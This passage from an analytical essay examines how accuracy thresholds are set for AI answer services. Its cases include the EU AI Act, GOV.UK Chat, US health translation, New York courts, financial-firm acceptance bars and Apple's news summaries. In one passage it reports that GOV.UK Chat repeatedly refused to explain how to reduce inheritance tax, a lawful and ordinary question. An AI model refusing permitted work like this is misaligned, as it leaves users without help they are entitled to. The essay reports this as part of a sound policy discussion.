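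A credit reporting agency can cite the difficulty of its task to defend itself against a claim for damages, but not to keep a false entry in someone's file. Caption viewers have no similar right to a correction, even when a live programme is repeated and the broadcaster has had time to fix the captions. In 2014 the FCC encouraged broadcasters to fix them before repeats where feasible. It could have required this without demanding the impossible of the person who typed the captions live.

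## How standards are set for AI systems that answer questions

ICAO tolerates misleading information on one runway approach in five million. AI services that answer questions seldom face a numerical limit like this. Most existing rules either require accuracy without giving a figure or require a person to check the output. Where no such rule applies, the provider decides when its service is good enough.

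### An "appropriate level of accuracy"

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently for as long as they are in use. A system is high-risk if its purpose is on a list of sensitive uses, such as grading students or deciding who gets public benefits, or if it is part of a product, such as a medical scanner, that an outside body must assess before sale. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain that the European Commission uses "accuracy" to mean how well a system performs the task it was designed for, rather than the share of its answers that are right.

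Under Recital 74, in the Act's preamble, an appropriate level of accuracy must suit the system's intended purpose and be in line with the general state of the art. The purpose test depends on the stakes, and the Commission has told the bodies writing technical standards to take account of risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The state-of-the-art test takes difficulty into account, because the difficulty of a task limits how well the best existing systems perform. If the best systems for reading handwritten benefit claims get 94% right, a provider can argue that its own system should not be expected to do better.

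The tests can conflict. Perhaps 94% is the best any system can do, but wrongly stopping a disabled person's payments is so harmful that 94% isn't good enough. The more natural reading is that a system has to pass both tests, since the Act is meant to keep unsafe systems off the market and a system doesn't become safe because its rivals are no better. On that reading, the state of the art could make the requirement stricter but not more lenient. Providers will probably prefer a more lenient reading, and when Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues wrote in April 2026, no case law, guideline or adopted standard settled the matter.

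One argument is that any claim of accuracy depends on four choices, each involving a value judgment: what to measure, how to combine the measurements, which data to test on, and where to set the threshold. Suppose a system identifies people who are entitled to a disability benefit. Its developers could measure the share of entitled people it finds, or the share of its picks who are entitled. The F1 score, a common way to combine these two measures, is twice their product divided by their sum. A system that finds 60% of entitled people and is right about 90% of its picks scores 0.72, the same as one that finds 90% of them and is right about 60% of its picks. But the first system leaves four in ten entitled people without the money, while the second approves many people who don't qualify.

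The developers must also decide whom to include in the test. If few of the test cases involve rare illnesses, a good result is weak evidence of accuracy for claimants who have them. Finally, they choose a threshold and decide whether every group has to reach it or only the average. The Act does require providers to justify their measures and to report accuracy for particular groups. That would help expose a case like the automated helpline that mishears one dialect.

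European standards bodies are drafting a technical standard on accuracy. Following it will be voluntary, but regulators will presume that a provider who does so complies with the EU AI Act. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues think the standard is unlikely to give numbers, because standards committees usually avoid hard value judgments, the uses are too varied, and experts don't agree on acceptable error rates. It will more likely tell providers how to choose, measure and document a level of accuracy. Since most providers may assess their own compliance, they will usually set the figure they have to meet. Regulators can check afterwards and impose fines of up to €15 million, or more for the largest companies.

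The Act originally scheduled these duties to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses and August 2028 at the latest for products.

Many answer services fall outside Article 15, because only high-risk systems are directly required to be accurate. Whether a system is high-risk depends on the purpose for which the provider offers it, so a search overview or general chatbot isn't high-risk just because someone asks it about benefits or polling day. A legal research tool made for judges counts as high-risk, but the same tool sold to solicitors probably doesn't, although a solicitor's client could lose just as much from a mistake.

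### GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK Chat is the British government's assistant that answers questions using the pages of its main website. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which builds it, has published results for more than two years and at first decided the service wasn't accurate enough.

UKAuthority's *GDS works on generative AI bot for GOV.UK* quotes an official describing the early experiments, who said that a chatbot like this would need "very high levels of accuracy" before the public could use it unmoderated. The Government Digital Service (GDS) invited 1,000 people to a pilot in late 2023, and nearly 70% of those who answered a survey found the responses useful. But GDS's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) concluded that the answers fell short of "the highest level of accuracy" that a site like GOV.UK needs. Some users also dismissed the risk of mistakes because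 they trusted GOV.UK, which suggests that a warning may work least well on an official service.

That post gave neither the pilot's score nor the score it should have reached. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) records a minister's later statement that the answers in this first test were accurate 80% of the time. GDS has since given 76% as its earliest benchmark. The figures may come from different samples or different definitions of an accurate answer.

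The Government Digital Service's *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024) announced the next pilot. It reported improved accuracy, again without a figure, and noted that nobody in the industry had reached 100% accuracy. The difficulty of the task is a good reason not to demand perfection, but it doesn't help anyone choose between requiring 80% and requiring 99%.

In that pilot, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on the web. A later pilot gave 641 people access through the GOV.UK app, where they asked 2,670 questions in four weeks. In October 2025, DSIT, the government's science and technology department, published an official record of the system, stating that the current version was "beating industry standards" without naming the standards.

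Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (March 2026) reported that accuracy had risen to 90% across all topics. Subject experts and automated tools scored the answers, counting one as accurate only if it met every standard that GOV.UK sets for its published pages. Many of the inaccurate answers dealt with only part of the question. The service answered 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% applies to the answers it gave, it answered about 79 of every 100 such questions accurately and about 9 inaccurately, and left 12 unanswered.

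The Government Digital Service (GDS) announced that it felt "confident to begin opening up access more widely", but it hadn't published 90% as a pass mark beforehand. Its *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) lists six criteria, including factual accuracy and completeness, but sets no minimum for any of them. Each new version had to improve on at least one criterion without getting worse on the others. That rule should make the service better over time, but even a very poor service could keep passing it. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister had told Parliament that the assessment included independent evaluation, but GDS both built the service and declared it ready.

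The decision may well have been right. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one −4, as in the voting example, the average answer was worth −0.20 at 76% accuracy and 0 at 80%, so GDS was right to hold the service back after the first pilot. At 90%, an answer is worth 0.50, or more if incomplete answers do less harm than false ones, so the service helps anyone whose alternative is worth less. For most users, the alternative is the GOV.UK page the answer came from, and its value depends on whether they would find and understand it.

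GDS has published little evidence about whether the chatbot's users end up with the right answer. According to DSIT's record, users found it faster and easier than browsing the site and about as good as the site's search function, but this is a finding about convenience. GDS also reported that the chatbot beat widely used consumer AI assistants on questions about government. According to Public Sector Network's *AI is exposing the organisation*, the minister Ian Murray told The Times that the chatbot was "much more accurate than the human context". A comparison with other chatbots can't support that claim, which would need a test against government helpline staff.

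The Government Digital Service (GDS) opened the service to all users of the app on 26 March 2026 and launched it officially on 14 May. By then more than 7,800 people had asked it over 15,000 questions, and GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reported that it was performing as well as in the pilot. In its press release, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, the government promised business owners "instant, reliable answers".

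Outsiders soon found mistakes. Think Digital Partners' *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* (2026) describes misleading answers about childcare and capital gains tax that the tax expert Dan Neidle had reported. *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), by LITRG, a charity-backed group that helps people on low incomes with tax, reports that the service wrongly told someone giving a house to a sister that no capital gains tax would arise. British tax law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so the giver could face a large bill. The group's tests suggested an accuracy below 90% on tax, though from a small sample. The service could average 90% across all topics and still do worse on tax, one of the subjects people ask about most, so a separate figure for tax would be more useful than the average.

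Users bear most of the cost of these errors. Which?, the consumer organisation, warns that someone who follows a wrong answer still owes the tax and may have to pay a penalty. The tax authority can be bound by its own bad advice if relying on it was reasonable and enforcing the law would be extremely unfair. Which? thinks this argument is unlikely to succeed because the app repeatedly tells people to check its answers. These warnings make the launch easier to defend, but they also make it harder for users to recover their losses.

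The Government Digital Service (GDS) designed the chatbot to give a partial answer, or none, rather than a misleading one. Which? found that it repeatedly refused to explain how to reduce inheritance tax. The chatbot also has no translation feature, because the government can't yet guarantee that translated answers would be accurate. The government can't guarantee the accuracy of answers in English either, so it is holding translations to a stricter standard. In August 2026, GDS's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) still called the service "an experimental AI tool", although every user of the app could already rely on it for tax questions.

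### Requiring a human translator

A 2024 rule from the US Department of Health and Human Services allows hospitals, insurers and others that receive federal health funding to use machine translation. A qualified human translator must review the translation if the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care, if accuracy is essential, or if the original contains complex, non-literal or technical language. In October 2025, a federal court struck down parts of the rule on gender identity, but its decision didn't concern translation.

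Under American caption rules, the FCC accepts more mistakes in live captions because live speech is hard to caption. The health department instead responds to the difficulty of translating a surgical consent form by requiring an extra check. The rules differ partly because a hospital has time to get a form reviewed, while a live captioner has almost none.

The health rule sets no maximum error rate, either for the machine alone or for the machine and translator together. If the machine mistranslates five sentences in a hundred and the translator catches four of them, the patient still gets one wrong sentence, so the protection depends on how carefully the translator works. The rule would also be hard to apply to a chatbot that answers within seconds, unless its provider had people approve a stock of answers in advance and the system declined all other questions.

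### Thresholds for lawyers and financial firms

Lawyers have time to check an AI tool's output, and courts increasingly require them to do so. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) examines the New York court system's rules and guidance. These include a model rule, which judges may adopt, requiring anyone who files a document to review AI-assisted text carefully. Guidance for legal aid organisations calls for success measures that include error rates. Lawyers' training materials suggest asking whether a tool has a known error rate and whether that rate is acceptable. Williams finds that nobody has the evidence to answer these questions for particular legal tasks.

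Careful review doesn't fully make up for the missing evidence. A lawyer can look up a suspicious citation, but would have to repeat the research to find out whether the tool overlooked a binding precedent. Written policies have limits as well. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a law firm required independent verification of AI output, but one of its lawyers filed invented material anyway.

Williams proposes measuring each tool's failure rate on each task and letting users set the highest rate they will accept for that task. A lawyer exploring an idea in a private memo could tolerate more invented citations than one filing a brief with a court. Williams doesn't specify the limits, because people differ in how much risk they will accept. For a filed brief, though, the acceptable rate of invented citations should be close to zero, since anyone with a legal database can check whether a case exists.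 Overlooked precedents are harder to prevent and may need a separate limit.

In their policy for judges and court staff, New York's courts deem general-purpose AI tools unsuitable for legal writing and research because the tools may invent citations. The rule covers the whole class of tools and sets no numerical threshold for reliability. It is easy to follow, but it would still exclude a general-purpose tool that became more reliable than the specialised ones.

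Numbers do appear in Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, which proposes two acceptance bars for AI tools in regulated financial firms. A tool clears the "demonstration bar" if it gets everything right in one run on one case, which is roughly what managers see in a sales presentation. The "production bar" has four parts:

- At least 99% of the items in the output are right, across all cases and repeated runs.
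- The same input always produces the same output.
- At least 95% of the passages that the tool quotes appear in the source document.
- The tool's stated confidence separates right items from wrong ones. If someone picks one of each at random, the right one should have the higher confidence at least 70% of the time. A useless score would manage 50%.

Ahuja tested four language models on six kinds of paperwork, such as extracting fees from fund documents and checking whether an account balances. Each model worked with plain instructions, with instructions to cite sources and state its confidence, and with a further round of checking its own work. Of the 72 combinations, 57 met the demonstration standard and 32 met the production standard. Three of the 25 that met only the demonstration standard had no problem with accuracy and failed the production standard only because they gave different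 outputs for the same input.

On the balancing task, one model answered only 32% of the items correctly. It was about as accurate as a coin toss at telling whether an account balanced, and worse at finding the size of the discrepancy. A manager who saw it answer one yes-or-no question correctly could easily have approved it.

The study also measured how much of the output a person would have to check to keep the remaining errors to 1%. With plain instructions, reviewers had to check everything, because nothing indicated which items were doubtful. When the tool cited sources and stated its confidence, they had to check 49%, and the remaining errors stayed within the limit in 17 of 20 tests on new cases. Making the tool check its own work reduced that share only to 44%, took about twice as long, and met the limit in 16 of 20 tests.

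These bars are one practitioner's view, and Ahuja doesn't present them as an industry standard. Four of the six tasks used artificial documents, which are tidier than real ones. All 32 passes came from those tasks, and none of the 24 combinations tested on real filings met the production bar. One answer key was wrong for a time, so two models lost marks for correct answers.

A 99% bar may also be less strict than it sounds. If a form has twelve fields and each is independently right 99% of the time, about one form in nine will contain a mistake. The bar is the same for harder tasks, which fits the view that difficulty shouldn't lower the standard, but it is also the same when the stakes are higher. Failing to match a client with a name on a watchlist counts the same as a false alarm, although Ahuja describes the first as a regulatory incident and the second as a cost.

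### Apple's news summaries

In late 2024, Apple introduced an AI feature on its phones that summarized groups of notifications, including news alerts. It withdrew the feature because of errors and later brought it back. One summary of BBC alerts falsely said that Luigi Mangione, who was accused of murdering an American insurance executive, had shot himself. Another said that the darts player Luke Littler had won the world championship, though he had not yet played the final. The BBC complained that the false claims appeared under its name.

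Apple suspended its summaries of alerts from news and entertainment apps in January 2025. Users lost very little, because their phones showed the original alerts instead, and most of those were already only a sentence long. The original alerts were almost as good as a perfect summary, so under the threshold formula, the summaries would have needed to be right nearly every time to be worth having.

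Apple brought back news summaries in the iPhone software it released in September 2025. It didn't announce an accuracy target or a test that the new version had passed. Instead, it let users choose whether to turn on summaries for news apps, and warned them beside that option that summarising might change the meaning of a headline. Apple in effect relied on the view that a warned user accepts the errors. That view is more plausible here than for Google's overviews, which appear by default, because Apple's users have to opt in. But a reader's choice to opt in doesn't mean that the BBC accepts the errors, since it had no say in that choice.

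### Setting the bar before or after the results

Few of these providers and regulators fixed a numerical threshold before they saw how well a system performed.

| Rule or service | Threshold published in advance | Who decides whether the system is good enough |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | "Appropriate" accuracy, with no number | Usually the provider, subject to later checks by regulators |
| GOV.UK Chat | None | GDS |
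| American health translations | No error rate, but human review in set circumstances | A qualified translator, for each text |
| New York courts' own use of AI | No general-purpose tools for legal research | The court system |
| Ahuja's production bar | Four numerical tests, for firms that adopt them | The firm running the tests |
| Apple's news summaries | None | Apple, then each user |

A provider that sets its accuracy threshold after testing can nearly always pick one it has met. Even a threshold set in advance is weak if the provider can keep retaking the test. Suppose a service is right 88% of the time and has to score at least 90% on a test of 200 questions. It has about a 23% chance of passing by luck. If the provider may run five such tests with new questions and publish the best result, the chance rises to about 72%. To prevent this, the provider would have to publish the threshold,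 the size of the test and the number of attempts before starting.

A passing test result can also go out of date. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, uses an AI tool to summarise asylum interviews for the officials who decide the cases. In October 2026, Open Rights Group, the campaign group that published *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, reported that later spot checks had found higher error rates than the tool's pilot. The ministry's experts had checked only 0.3% of the summaries the tool produced between April and July. Asylum seekers were not told that officials were using the tool, so they had little chance of noticing a mistake in their own summary.
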